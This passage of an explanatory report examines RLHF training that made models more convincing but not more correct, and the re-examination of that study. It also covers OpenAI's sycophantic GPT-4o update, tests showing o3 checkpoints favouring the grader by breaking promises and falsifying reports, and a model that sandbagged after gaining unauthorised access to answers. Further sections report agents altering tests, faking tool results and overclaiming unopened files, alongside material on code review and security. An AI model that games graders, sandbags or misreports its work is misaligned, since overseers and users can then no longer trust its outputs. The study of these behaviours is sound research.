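These figures can also be used to estimate how much of the extra approval went to wrong outputs. Approving one more wrong output raises both the approval rate and the rate of wrong verdicts, while approving one more correct output raises the first and lowers the second. So if correctness stayed the same, the share of all outputs that were wrong and approved rose by half the sum of the changes in those two rates. For programming, this comes to about 14 points, which is the whole gain in approval. For reading with the general reward model, it is 8.4 of the 9.4 points. With the task-specific one, it is 10.8 points, more than the total gain, because evaluators also approved fewer correct answers.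 Their verdicts in that setting were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than random guessing.

The evaluators used the full three minutes when reading answers from either version, and they spent slightly longer on programs from the later version (558 seconds against 540), so carelessness doesn't explain the result. A few gullible people don't explain it either, since error rates rose for 71% and 76% of the evaluators in the two reading settings and for 90% of the programmers. However, the programming result comes from only ten people, and its p-value of 0.049 is just below the usual cut-off of 0.05.

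The time limit probably matters a lot. A passage of 5,000 tokens is very roughly 3,700 words, so evaluators would have to read more than 1,200 words per minute to finish it in three minutes. They could only skim the passage and had to rely on the model's argument. People can do this task well when they have enough time, since the correct answers in QuALITY come from groups of three to five people who had as long as they wanted. Wen and colleagues didn't test how the effect changes with more time or more skilled evaluators.

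### How the wrong outputs persuaded

Before RLHF, the model's arguments for wrong answers were often visibly flawed. One defended answer A in detail, then gave reasons for answer B. The model also invented evidence that was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant to the answer. After RLHF, it still invented evidence, but now the evidence fitted the argument. In a question about open-access journals, the model backed the wrong answer with named studies and sums of money, and an evaluator gave the statistics as a reason to agree. In other cases, it quoted real fragments of the passage that seemed to support the wrong answer, so an evaluator who checked the passage would have found the quotations there.

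After RLHF, the wrong programs were harder to read. They had fewer helper functions (small named pieces that do one job each) and more tangled logic, which led evaluators to rely more on testing the programs than on following how they worked, and the programs passed those tests. In one example, the program from after RLHF passed 26.8% of the official tests, compared with 58.3% for the one from before. But it passed every test the evaluator wrote, while the earlier program failed the first one. The programs from after RLHF also contained fewer of the mistakes that evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

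As a control, the team trained models with a reward for actual correctness and had evaluators judge their outputs on 160 of the questions. Correctness rose, and accepted errors increased much less than with the reward that imitated human approval. The models' arguments on the reading questions were often unconvincing, since they did not affect the reward, and evaluators tended to say they were unsure. On the programming tasks, evaluators' confidence better matched whether the programs were correct than it had before.

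The team also tried to detect flawed programs from the model's internal activity. Other researchers had deliberately trained a model to write flawed programs when a trigger appeared in the prompt, and one type of detector found those programs almost perfectly. On the RLHF model, it did little better than chance. A detector that works on deliberately planted faults may therefore be no use against errors that training produces by accident.

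### What the re-examination found

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll had meant to build on this work and began by rerunning the reading experiment. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), they report the same pattern as the original, but also that the trained model gave the same letter for about 98% of the questions, A in some runs and B in others. Even before reinforcement learning, the original team's published version answered B 88.5% of the time. They trace this to two features of the code.

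The code cut the text the model received to 482 tokens, about a tenth of an average passage. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, compared the full and shortened stories and judged that the shortened one no longer settled the question in 86–88% of cases. GPT-4o can misjudge this, but it answered 92–95% of the questions correctly when given the full stories, so the estimate is probably not far off.

The reward model received the question, the two answers and the model's argument, but not the story. It could therefore score how an argument sounded but could not check it against the facts. Accuracy in the original experiment was about 52% before reinforcement learning and 50% after it, on questions where guessing gives 50%. In the formula above, p had almost no room to rise, so the argument was the only thing left to improve.

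Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model after changing several things. They switched to Llama 3.1, which can take in much longer texts, gave the full story to both the model and the reward model, and had the model give its reasons before its answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. (A training curve in their appendix instead runs from 36% to 70%. A start that far below chance probably means that many early responses contained no usable answer.)

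Another run kept the newer model but went back to the shortened stories and a reward model without access to the story. Accuracy hardly rose above chance, so access to the story clearly matters for learning to answer correctly. But the researchers no longer saw reward hacking, which they define as training reward going up while accuracy goes down. This is hard to reconcile with their summary, which attributes the reward hacking entirely to the missing information. The change of model or the order of reasons and answer must also have contributed. Their definition is also narrow. It excludes cases where the reward rises while accuracy stays near chance, even though the model's arguments may have become more persuasive without becoming more correct, which was the original complaint.

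Wen's team replied that the limited information was part of the design, because people who evaluate outputs in practice also work with limited information. They pointed to an earlier study whose human judges could not read the full story either. Chandna and colleagues answer that those judges had other aids, and that the original paper never mentions these restrictions. The second point is slightly too strong, because an appendix to the original paper lists what the reward model received, and the story isn't on the list. But the list also omits the story for the model in training, which did get part of it, so no reader could have worked out the set-up from the appendix.

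The reply has some merit. A rater who compares two long reports in a few minutes is not in a much better position to judge them than a reward model that can't see the story. But the model being trained should have the document, because people who ask about a document normally supply it. It is hard to call the experiment ordinary RLHF when the model sees only a tenth of the story and the reward model sees none of it.

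The critics' evidence is also limited. They reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study, partly because each run took eight high-end processors about three days. So nobody has shown that people would accept fewer errors from the model trained on full stories. That model is right more often, but its remaining errors could be just as convincing.

For programming, the critics found that the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited each program to 384 tokens. A tight limit might encourage dense, hard-to-read code, but the critics did not rerun this part with longer limits. If the control model described above, which trained on all the official tests, worked under the same limits, then the limits alone can't explain why the other model's programs misled people. A reward based on two easy tests is the more likely cause. Plenty of real software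 has few tests or none, although a careful developer with 34 tests available would use more than two.

The critics give no reason to doubt the measurements on people, which found that evaluators accepted many more errors after the model's training. These results show that a model can become more persuasive without becoming more correct when the reward is assigned without access to the correct answer. The experiment can't establish how often this happens in commercial systems, where the model and the grader usually have more information. The corrected run suggests that when a model can find the right answer, giving it may be the easiest way to get a high reward.

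### The flattering version of GPT-4o

Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback gives a model an incentive to mislead, and that this has happened in products trained on feedback from users. Their doubts are about feedback from annotators, the people developers pay to rate outputs. The distinction is sensible, because an annotator works from guidelines and has no stake in the answer, while someone who asks whether their business plan is good may prefer to hear yes.

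In April 2025, an OpenAI update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT made the model flatter users, endorse their doubts, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions. OpenAI completed the release on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday it had seen enough problems to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added, among other changes, a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward, which had kept flattery in check, and that users' clicks probably favoured agreeable responses.

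Suppose a training reward gives correctness a weight of 0.8 and users' clicks a weight of 0.2. If some way of phrasing answers lowers the correctness score by 0.1 but raises the click score by 0.5, the total reward changes by −0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = +0.02. Training then favours that phrasing although correctness has four times the weight, so even a small weight on approval can make answers less correct if approval is easy to gain.

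OpenAI's checks before the release missed the problem. The new version did well on the standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. If a model has learned to please users, though, asking more of them whether they like it won't reveal the problem. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test specifically for flattery. It gave the positive results more weight than the testers' impressions, and later said this was the wrong decision.

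This is better evidence about real products than an experiment on small models, but it is less precise. OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment, and it made several changes at once, so the clicks may not have been the main cause. It also gave no figures on wrong answers. Flattering users is different from getting them to accept errors, although a user who is told that a bad plan is brilliant may well accept it.

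The case supports the critics' distinction between users and annotators, since the suspect signal came from users. The distinction isn't sharp, though. The general reward model in the disputed experiment was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, where people rate responses to their own prompts. And annotators, such as the InstructGPT labellers, lack the expertise to judge some requests.

### Models that side with the grader

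A model might also learn to satisfy the grader, meaning whatever scores its outputs, instead of the people it works for. This is hard to observe because, as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, such a model behaves exactly like one that tries to satisfy the developer.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what the model had learned about the grader. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research, took four versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run, which was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. They trained copies of each version on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers X and OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite. In the other copy's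 documents, the preferences are reversed. The measure is

gap = (rate of X when the grader wants X) − (rate of X when leadership wants X)

A positive gap means that the model's behaviour follows the grader. Using both copies matters because a model that learns only that the grader likes a certain style may conclude that users like it too and adopt it for their sake, a problem that came up in earlier trials.

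Most of the tests concerned harmless questions of style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. On average across 14 coding evaluations, the gap in favour of the grader grew between the earliest and the latest version, whether the documents set the grader against the leadership, users or an invented European law. The gap changed much less when the documents set two of these others against each other.

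The researchers then tested honesty. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it will not use a certain file-editing tool, and must then choose between keeping the promise and completing the job. The late version broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finished tasks and leadership that wants honesty, and 9% of the time when those roles were reversed. The early version's rates were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The gap also widened in a second task, which tempted the model to falsify regulatory reports.

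Højmark and colleagues checked their method on models they had each trained to please a particular party. The method generally identified that party, but the model trained to please users still leaned towards the grader in three of four evaluations. The growth during o3's training was also smaller and less certain in two of the four main coding evaluations. The researchers limit their claims to the tasks they tested, and the o3 versions were unfinished and lacked the safety training that a released model gets.

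Nobody in this study had to check an output, so it can't show that people accept more errors. It does make one step in Wen's argument more plausible, that reinforcement learning can teach a model to pursue a good score even when this conflicts with what its developer wants. It also suggests that automatic tests don't fully protect against this. The researchers chose coding because developers train models on it so heavily, and they expected the tendency to be strongest there. They also cite Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos model, which had gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task. The model deliberately submitted a worse solution, on the grounds that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

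### Training without an automatic test

For much of mathematics and programming, a developer can compute the reward by comparing the final answer with a known one or by running tests. This takes little effort, and the reward does not depend on how convincing the output sounds, but it is only as good as the answer key or the tests. Stories, advice and business plans cannot be checked this way, so developers have to base the reward on a person's judgement or a model's imitation of it.

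The reward model used in RLHF, also called a preference model, is the oldest of these methods. Training one doesn't require defining a good answer, so it can be used for almost any task, but it also learns the raters' tastes and oversights.

A developer can instead write a rubric, which is a list of what a good response should contain, and set the reward to the weighted share of criteria that a response meets. For example, a rubric for a memo comparing ways to cut an office's heating bill might give 2 points for stating the cost of every option and 3 points for giving a source for every cost. A memo with all the costs but no sources scores 2/5 = 0.4. A memo with made-up costs and made-up sources scores 1 if the grader looks only at the memo. The rubric makes the standard explicit, but a person or a program still has to check the facts.

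The grader is usually another language model, since people are too slow to grade every response during training. It reads the response together with a rubric or a general instruction and returns a score. The corrected reading experiment used a written scale, prompting the reward model to give a low score if both the argument and the answer were wrong, a medium score if only the answer was right, and a high score if both were right. Model graders can also select training examples. When Højmark and colleagues built models to please a particular party, they used a model grader to keep only the attempts that ended in the action that party preferred, then trained on those.

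Such a grader is more trustworthy on some tasks than on others. GDPval's automated grader agreed with experts nearly as often as the experts agreed with each other, but they were agreeing on which work they preferred. If the grader and the experts both overlook a miscalculation, they can still agree, and training does not penalize the error.

Companies combine these signals. OpenAI says it rewards ChatGPT's models for answers that are correct, helpful and safe, that follow its published rules for model behaviour, and that users like. The choice of signals and their relative weights shape how the model behaves, and OpenAI says finding the right set is difficult.

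One practical lesson from the reading dispute is to give the grader the material it needs. In the corrected set-up, the reward model's prompt includes the whole story and marks whether each quotation matches the text word for word. This reduces part of a hard judgement to a lookup. It works because the quotations can be compared with the story, whereas a proposal for a new product has no such source text.

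### Whether the gap between kinds of task is growing

If training works best where a program can check the result, models should improve fastest on such tasks. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between performance on verifiable tasks, where success is easy to check, and open-ended ones. They expect AI capabilities in general to keep improving quickly. Their main evidence for the chasm is a first trial in which expert reviewers unambiguously rejected research papers written by leading agents. This trial shows a weakness at one point in time, but showing that the gap is growing would require results from at least two.

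METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, added more open-ended tasks to its tests in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). One asked models to design new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that the researchers found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But some newer models, such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5, now rate as "borderline above the bar" in designing evaluations, whereas models a year earlier were clearly below it. Models have improved at open-ended work, but these results can't show whether such work is falling further behind.

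OpenAI's figures on its own research, from *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026), are also mixed. The company found that its models did worse on employees' real tasks than on easier, verifiable ones, according to Newsroom America. But performance on the real tasks is improving fast. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the estimated share agents completed without human help rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight hours.

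The same estimates range from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs a finished model for its users. People can check that code by running and timing it, so ease of checking can't be the only reason agents do better on some tasks than others.

Todd (2026), in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, argues that people confuse models being worse at a task with models improving at it slowly. Todd holds that verifiability is a matter of degree, so the usual training methods still work on harder-to-check tasks but take longer, and that skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to others. One of Todd's examples is a test of realistic legal work, on which GPT-5.4 completed no tasks in March 2026 and GPT-6.2 completed about 16% in November. Todd allows that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average.

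Some of these examples are stronger than others. In one benchmark, models and experts score the same arguments from philosophy, decision theory and AI safety, and a model's result depends on how closely its scores match the experts'. A model can't improve its result by sounding convincing, because no one reads its case for the scores it gives. If the trend since 2023 continues, models will match human experts on this benchmark in the first half of 2028. Todd also cites rising scores in side-by-side ratings of creative writing, which measure approval. Those ratings would rise if the writing improved, but also if the models had only learned what wins a quick comparison.

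Models are therefore improving at open-ended tasks, but they are still worse at them than at tasks a program can check. Whether the gap is growing is unsettled, because finding out would require comparable measurements of both kinds of task over several years. Newsroom America reports that Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish. Someone has to judge each result, which takes about as much effort and skill for a benchmark as it does for a user.

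## Code that developers accept without reading every line

Code seems easier to check than other hard-to-check work because a developer can run it. Developers check programs with tests, which are short pieces of code that run the program on a chosen input and compare the result with the expected answer. If a coding agent's change passes the tests, a developer can accept it without reading all of it. How often this goes wrong depends on what the tests don't check.

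### What a passing test leaves open

Suppose a developer asks a model for a function that reports whether two bookings of a meeting room clash. The model writes:

```python
def clash(start_a, end_a, start_b, end_b):
    return start_a <= start_b < end_a
```

The function checks whether booking B starts during booking A. The developer tries two cases, and the function gets both right. It returns True when A runs from 9 to 11 and B from 10 to 12, and False when A runs from 9 to 10 and B from 11 to 12. But if A runs from 10 to 12 and B from 9 to 11, it returns False although the bookings overlap from 10 to 11. It misses every clash in which B starts first, which is about half of them if the two bookings are equally likely to start first. The correct condition is `start_a < end_b and start_b < end_a`.

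Developers often measure how much of a program their tests run. Here the tests run 100% of the function, since it has only one working line, but that figure doesn't show which inputs they missed. Someone reading the function might spot the problem sooner by noticing that it never uses `end_b`.

A third test would have caught this mistake. Other problems are harder to test for. Even with a correct `clash` function, the booking program might let any user cancel anyone else's booking. The rest of the program might store times in minutes instead of hours. It might already contain a function that detects clashes. Everything would work today, but whoever changes the booking rules next year would have to find and update both copies.

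### Patches that passed the tests but not the maintainers

The SWE-bench benchmark scores models with tests of this kind. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the Verified version has 500 human-validated tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task starts from a real report of a bug or missing feature, and the model responds with a patch, a set of changes to the code.

In a real project, a patch also has to satisfy a maintainer, someone responsible for what goes into the shared code. METR (2026) asked four active maintainers from three of these projects to review 296 patches by five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025; 265 of the patches had passed the tests. The maintainers worked on GitHub, the website they normally use for this, and decided whether to merge each patch (accept it into the project) or request changes. METR didn't tell them whether a person or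 a model had written each patch.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches written by people, all of which the projects had merged. They accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided the models' scores by 68% to adjust for strict or inconsistent reviewing. If the maintainers would merge 34% of a model's patches, for example, its adjusted score is 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would not have merged about half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

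Some of the rejected patches didn't fix the reported problem, and others broke code elsewhere in the project. Many were only badly written, for instance because they were too wordy or ignored the project's conventions. When METR compared successive Claude models, part of the progress was a shift from patches that failed the tests to patches that failed only on quality. A badly written patch can still compute the right answer, so the rejection rate overstates how often code that passes its tests is wrong.

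The comparison also somewhat disadvantages the models. Each had one attempt, whereas a human contributor usually revises a patch after getting comments. METR says that better prompting might fix many of the problems and doesn't claim that agents are incapable of writing acceptable patches. On the other hand, it told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which they would normally ask for. The maintainers also worked without their projects' usual automatic checks. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the share may be different for current agents.

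Harder tests can also reveal faulty patches. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, used SWE-ABS, a strengthened set of tests for the same benchmark. By their count, 18.6% of the patches that had passed the original tests failed the stronger ones (2,682 of 14,446).

That figure may be too high, because the stronger tests are derived from each project's official fix and can check for details that were not in the bug report. OpenAI describes a similar fault in benchmark tests taken from real code changes, where developers had written the tests to validate one particular solution. Shen and colleagues used a model to examine 52 of the patches they had classed as wrong in a smaller sample. The model classified the tested behaviour as clearly required by the bug report in 6 cases, not required in 32 and unclear in 14. The true share of wrong patches among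 those that pass may therefore be well below 18.6%, though still too high for a developer to treat passing as proof that a patch is correct.

### Feeling faster

Reviewing and repairing an agent's code takes time, and developers seem to be poor judges of how much. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks from large open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI tools. When AI tools were allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

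The developers' tasks took 19% longer with AI. They had expected AI to cut the time per task by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had saved 20%. Outside experts were even further off, with economists predicting a saving of 39% and machine learning researchers 38%.

The measured time included making the changes that another developer requested in review. The projects had very high standards, and merged code rarely contained mistakes, so the trial measured how long it takes to produce code that passes careful review. Developers who accept an agent's first working version would finish sooner but leave more faults in the code. Becker and colleagues also say that many of the likely causes of the slowdown were specific to this setting, and they caution against applying the result to other kinds of work or to later models.

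METR began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025. METR (2026) reported in February that ten developers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new participants took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so the data on their own don't establish that AI saved time.

METR thinks the true saving is probably larger, because the developers who expected most from AI increasingly refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people from taking part. Developers who ran several agents at once had trouble reporting how long each task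 took.

This kind of selection may have affected the first trial too. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant recalls being reluctant to submit important or daunting tasks because they might have to do them without AI. The participant could believe the early tools had slowed them down, but found this much harder to believe of the models released a few months later.

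More recent estimates are self-reported. In a May 2026 survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI, while the median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group, perhaps because they had the earlier trial in mind. Developers probably work faster with current agents than they did in early 2025. But the earlier trial showed that people can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down, so developers' sense that they saved time is weak evidence that they did, and even weaker evidence that they checked the code enough.

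### How developers review code now

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026 for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. To review an agent's code, 63% compared the output with the requirements and 56% inspected the diff (the list of changed lines). Fewer relied on automated tests (38%), another developer (21%) or another AI tool (12%).

Even among people who use agents regularly, reading code remains more common than relying on tests. But 55% of respondents had trouble reviewing large changes or changes spread over many files, and 51% found it hard to spot problems in code that looks plausible. 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the amount of code agents produce. Half said they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long.

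These volunteers were describing their own habits, perhaps flatteringly. Wu and colleagues also discarded almost two thirds of the 583 submissions, mostly because people had answered too quickly. Still, the pressure on reviewers is plausible given how much code there is to read. Epoch AI had three AI models estimate how long an experienced developer without AI would need to reproduce each change merged into OpenAI's Codex project. On a small but growing share of individual contributors' working days, the estimated total was more than 24 hours. A contributor who produces that much in a day can't have spent long on each line, nor can a single colleague who reviews it all the same day.

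Reviewers say they are stricter with AI-written code. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, asked 239 people with experience of reviewing code the same questions about changes written by people and by AI. The table shows what they said would most often convince them to approve a change, and what they would typically do if they couldn't verify part of it in time:

| Answer | Human-written change | AI-written change |
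| --- | --- | --- |
| Convinced by tests of the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Convinced by reasoning through the critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| If unsure, block approval until resolved | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| If unsure, approve and record the doubt | 19.8% | 5.5% |

Respondents gave several reasons for the difference. A reviewer can ask a colleague what they intended their code to do, and usually knows the colleague's track record. An agent may also have written the tests and explanations that come with its code, so those need checking too. This concern is reasonable, because the assumption that the second booking always starts later may well lead a model to write both the faulty `clash` function and tests that never try the other order.

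The survey can't show that reviewers act on this caution. Rahman and colleagues also describe an experiment in which Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers to accept or reject revisions labelled as written by a person or an AI. The label made no statistically supported difference to their decisions, but more complex code led them to accept more wrong revisions.

Records from open-source projects are similarly hard to interpret. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that over half of the agent-written changes that projects merged in mid-2025 had not been reviewed by anyone. By early 2026 that share had fallen towards 14%, about the same as for human-written changes. But for 40.1% of agent-written changes, the only person who examined the code was the developer who ran the agent. For human-written changes, the share without an independent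 reviewer was 21.5%. Agents' code gets more independent review than people's if that developer counts as a reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author. The records also can't show how carefully anyone read the code.

Careless reading does seem to let more bugs through. Latif, Raihan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, surveyed 116 professional developers in Bangladesh, and all but one had accepted AI-written code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug. That figure doesn't measure how often they accept bugs, and most experienced developers have probably also approved a colleague's bug at some point. The more informative finding is that developers who read carefully reported accepting fewer bugs, although they may also differ in other ways, such as having more time.

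### Security

A security hole is easy to miss in testing because the program still works for its legitimate users. *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (Baltes, Cheong and Treude, 2026) collects online discussions in which developers complain about low-quality AI output. In one case, an AI-written change made a program skip most of its checks on what each user is allowed to do. Ordinary tests might miss this unless they include an action that the program should refuse.

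Developers who know about security risks don't always mention them to the model. Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *From Preventive to Reactive*, interviewed 15 professional software engineers about security and then watched them complete security-relevant tasks with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of the engineers included a security requirement in their first prompt, including those who had just explained the relevant vulnerability in the interview. The model tended to produce code that worked but lacked protections unless the engineer asked for them.

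According to Bappy and colleagues, people who write code themselves think about security as they write, whereas people who use an assistant tend to put it off until they review the result, when they are often short of time. Participants trusted routine code and security-critical code about equally, and more experienced engineers did not reliably do better. The study had only 15 participants and one set of tasks, so its results can explain how vulnerabilities get past developers but can't be used to estimate how common they are.

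Bappy and colleagues cite two older studies. In one, about 40% of the code that GitHub Copilot generated for high-risk scenarios was exploitable. In the other, developers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, but were more likely to believe it was secure. Both studies tested early tools, and the first deliberately chose scenarios where mistakes are dangerous, so the 40% figure isn't a reliable estimate for ordinary code or current models.

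An agent can also do damage that reviewing its code won't reveal, such as deleting a database or leaking a password. While it works, it may ask permission to run a command, read a file containing passwords or connect to an outside service. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% of respondents often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the figure was still 61%. Approving a familiar, harmless command this way is sensible, and the survey didn't ask about individual decisions.

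### People who cannot read code

Some people now build software by telling an agent what they want, though they cannot read the code it writes. They can test only what appears on the screen.

A yoga teacher who has an agent build a website for booking classes can test it by booking a class, checking that it appears in the calendar and cancelling it. She will notice if a button doesn't work. She probably won't notice if the site sends every client's phone number to every visitor's browser, because the page doesn't display the numbers, though anyone who knows how to inspect the data can find them. Nor will she see what happens when two clients book the last place at the same moment. Clicking around for longer doesn't help much, because neither problem shows up when one person uses the site normally.

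The surveys and experiments above concern developers and reviewers, so their numbers don't apply to her. Evidence about people in her position is mostly anecdotal. In one of the discussions that Baltes and colleagues collected, a designer had used AI to build a complete web application. The company then hired a freelancer to repair the code, and the freelancer removed more than 90 of its 100 files. The story is second-hand, and the researchers searched specifically for discussions of "AI slop", so they were bound to find failures. Still, it illustrates that a program's appearance may reveal little about its code.

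Some engineers in the study by Bappy and colleagues routinely asked the assistant, once the program worked, whether any security concerns remained. Bappy and colleagues considered this effective when people did it. The yoga teacher can ask the same question in a minute, but she can't judge whether the answer is complete or whether the repair worked.

How much checking the program needs depends on what she uses it for. A tool that only she uses to plan her lessons needs little, since she will see most of the errors that affect her. Once it stores other people's data or takes their payments, she needs someone who can read the relevant code, or an established service to handle those parts.

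### Whether anybody needs to read it all

Some developers think that reading every line is becoming unnecessary. In some of the articles and discussions that Agarwal and colleagues analysed, people argue that AI reviewers could take over, or that agents could check their own work. This view has some merit, because developers have always relied on code they haven't read, such as the libraries that most programs use. Human review is also less dependable than it may seem. METR's maintainers rejected nearly a third of the human patches that their own projects had once accepted. If people have to skim thousands of lines, their approval may not be worth much.

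Developers who don't read every line usually rely on a combination of thorough tests, small changes and automated review. Better tests help, since the stronger SWE-ABS tests rejected patches that the original tests had accepted. But somebody has to make sure that the tests check the right things. In the discussions that Baltes and colleagues studied, developers describe agents that altered tests so that broken code would pass. One agent invented outside services and then wrote stand-ins for them, which made the connection look as if it worked. Anyone who lets an agent write both the code and the tests should at least read the tests.

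Small changes help mainly because a reviewer can read every line. Reviewers report difficulty with large changes, and complex code led developers to accept more errors in the experiment. Some teams refuse to review changes of more than 500 lines. But small changes can still be poor. The human patches for the tasks METR used averaged only about 17 lines, and the maintainers still rejected about half of the AI patches that had passed the tests.

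Shen and colleagues tested automated review by giving three Claude 5.5 models 90 patches that agents had written for Django, a framework for building websites. All the patches had passed the original tests, but 55 were wrong according to the researchers' corrected labels. The reviewers could read the project's code, run it and write their own tests. The best result came from Opus 5.5, the strongest of the three models, at high effort. It accepted 25 of the 55 wrong patches (45%) and rejected only 2 of the 35 correct ones, at a cost of about 12 cents per review.

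If 16.7% of incoming patches are wrong, as the stronger tests suggest for Django, 8.8% of the patches this reviewer accepts would be wrong. That is a good return on 12 cents, but somebody else would still have to catch a lot of errors. At low effort, Opus accepted 67% of the wrong patches. Models approved the patch in every review where they did no reasoning before the verdict.

The reviewers may be better than these figures suggest, because many of the patches counted as wrong failed tests for behaviour that the bug report may not have required. In every setting, the models accepted a smaller share of the wrong patches when the report clearly required the tested behaviour, though there were only six such patches. It is also unclear how well the result carries over to private code, because Django's official fixes are public and Opus could reproduce much of them from memory. Memory did not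 obviously help, since the reviews that drew on it accepted more of the wrong patches, perhaps because those patches were harder to judge. Two of the three researchers work for Trust My Bot, whose software uses AI reviewers in this way, but the result gives little support for letting such reviewers decide alone.

A more moderate proposal is to sort changes by risk. Automated checks handle a new button label, while a person reads anything that affects logins, payments or stored data. This reserves careful reading for changes where a missed error would do serious harm, and it matches what many projects already require. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of AI policies in popular GitHub projects, in which 78% of the policies allowed AI-assisted contributions and 74% required a person to be involved.

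Individual developers don't seem to review riskier code more closely on their own initiative. Wu and colleagues asked developers how much independence they gave their agents in 11 kinds of work. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in the answers, while differences between kinds of work explained only 2.1%. For most types of agent action, respondents who worked on safety-critical systems, where a failure could injure someone, reported approving the action without close review more often than other respondents did. A team that wants to read less code therefore has to agree beforehand which parts somebody must always read, because its members are unlikely to make that distinction on their own.

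## What coding agents say about their own work

Developers who no longer read every line of code often use the agent's own report to choose which lines to read. A coding agent can work unattended for hours, and the transcript of every step is tedious to read after a long session, so the user may look only at the summary at the end. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) points out that later agents also rely on such summaries when they take over unfinished work. A false statement that the first reader misses may therefore never be checked again.

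Suppose a café owner asks an agent to list which of her 40 supplier contracts renew automatically. The agent opens only 25 but reports that it reviewed all 40 and found three. The three may be right, but the owner now believes that the other 37 will expire. If the agent had reported that it read only 25, she would have known to check the other 15.

The agent in this example is overclaiming, which means reporting work as done when the agent's own record shows it was not. A program can detect much overclaiming even when the task is hard to check. For example, judging whether an agent has understood a contract takes legal knowledge, but the transcript lists which contracts the agent opened.

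### Files the agents never opened

Some tests are designed to obstruct the agent. In an example from *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025), the tool for downloading a file doesn't work. Instead of reporting the failure, a deceptive agent makes up the file's contents, saves them and reports success.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) instead tests what agents do when nothing stops them from finishing. Its test suite, OverclaimBench, has five tasks: turning a software team's backlog into a planning brief, vetting a collection of mathematical proofs, auditing the security of a billing service, reviewing a computer system's configuration, and deciding whether a payments service is ready for release. The files for each task fit within every model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. The prompts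 put no pressure on the agent to cheat and instructed it to report how it had scoped its review.

Twelve models attempted each task 20 times, except that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks involving code. That left 1,140 runs. The eight commercial models ran in their developers' own software, such as Claude Code, and the four open ones ran in Claude Code.

A program checked which files the agent had opened by searching the output of the agent's tools for lines that appeared in only one file. One such line was enough to count the file as opened, even if it came up in a keyword search. A language model, Claude Opus 4.8, then received the list of opened and unopened files, along with the agent's final message and saved report. It sorted the incomplete reviews into those that admitted the gap, those that did not mention it, and those that explicitly claimed to have read files in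 full when at least one of those files was unopened.

The agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of these incomplete reviews, the report misled the reader, either by a false claim (52.8%) or by silence (27.5%). The table gives the figures for some of the models:

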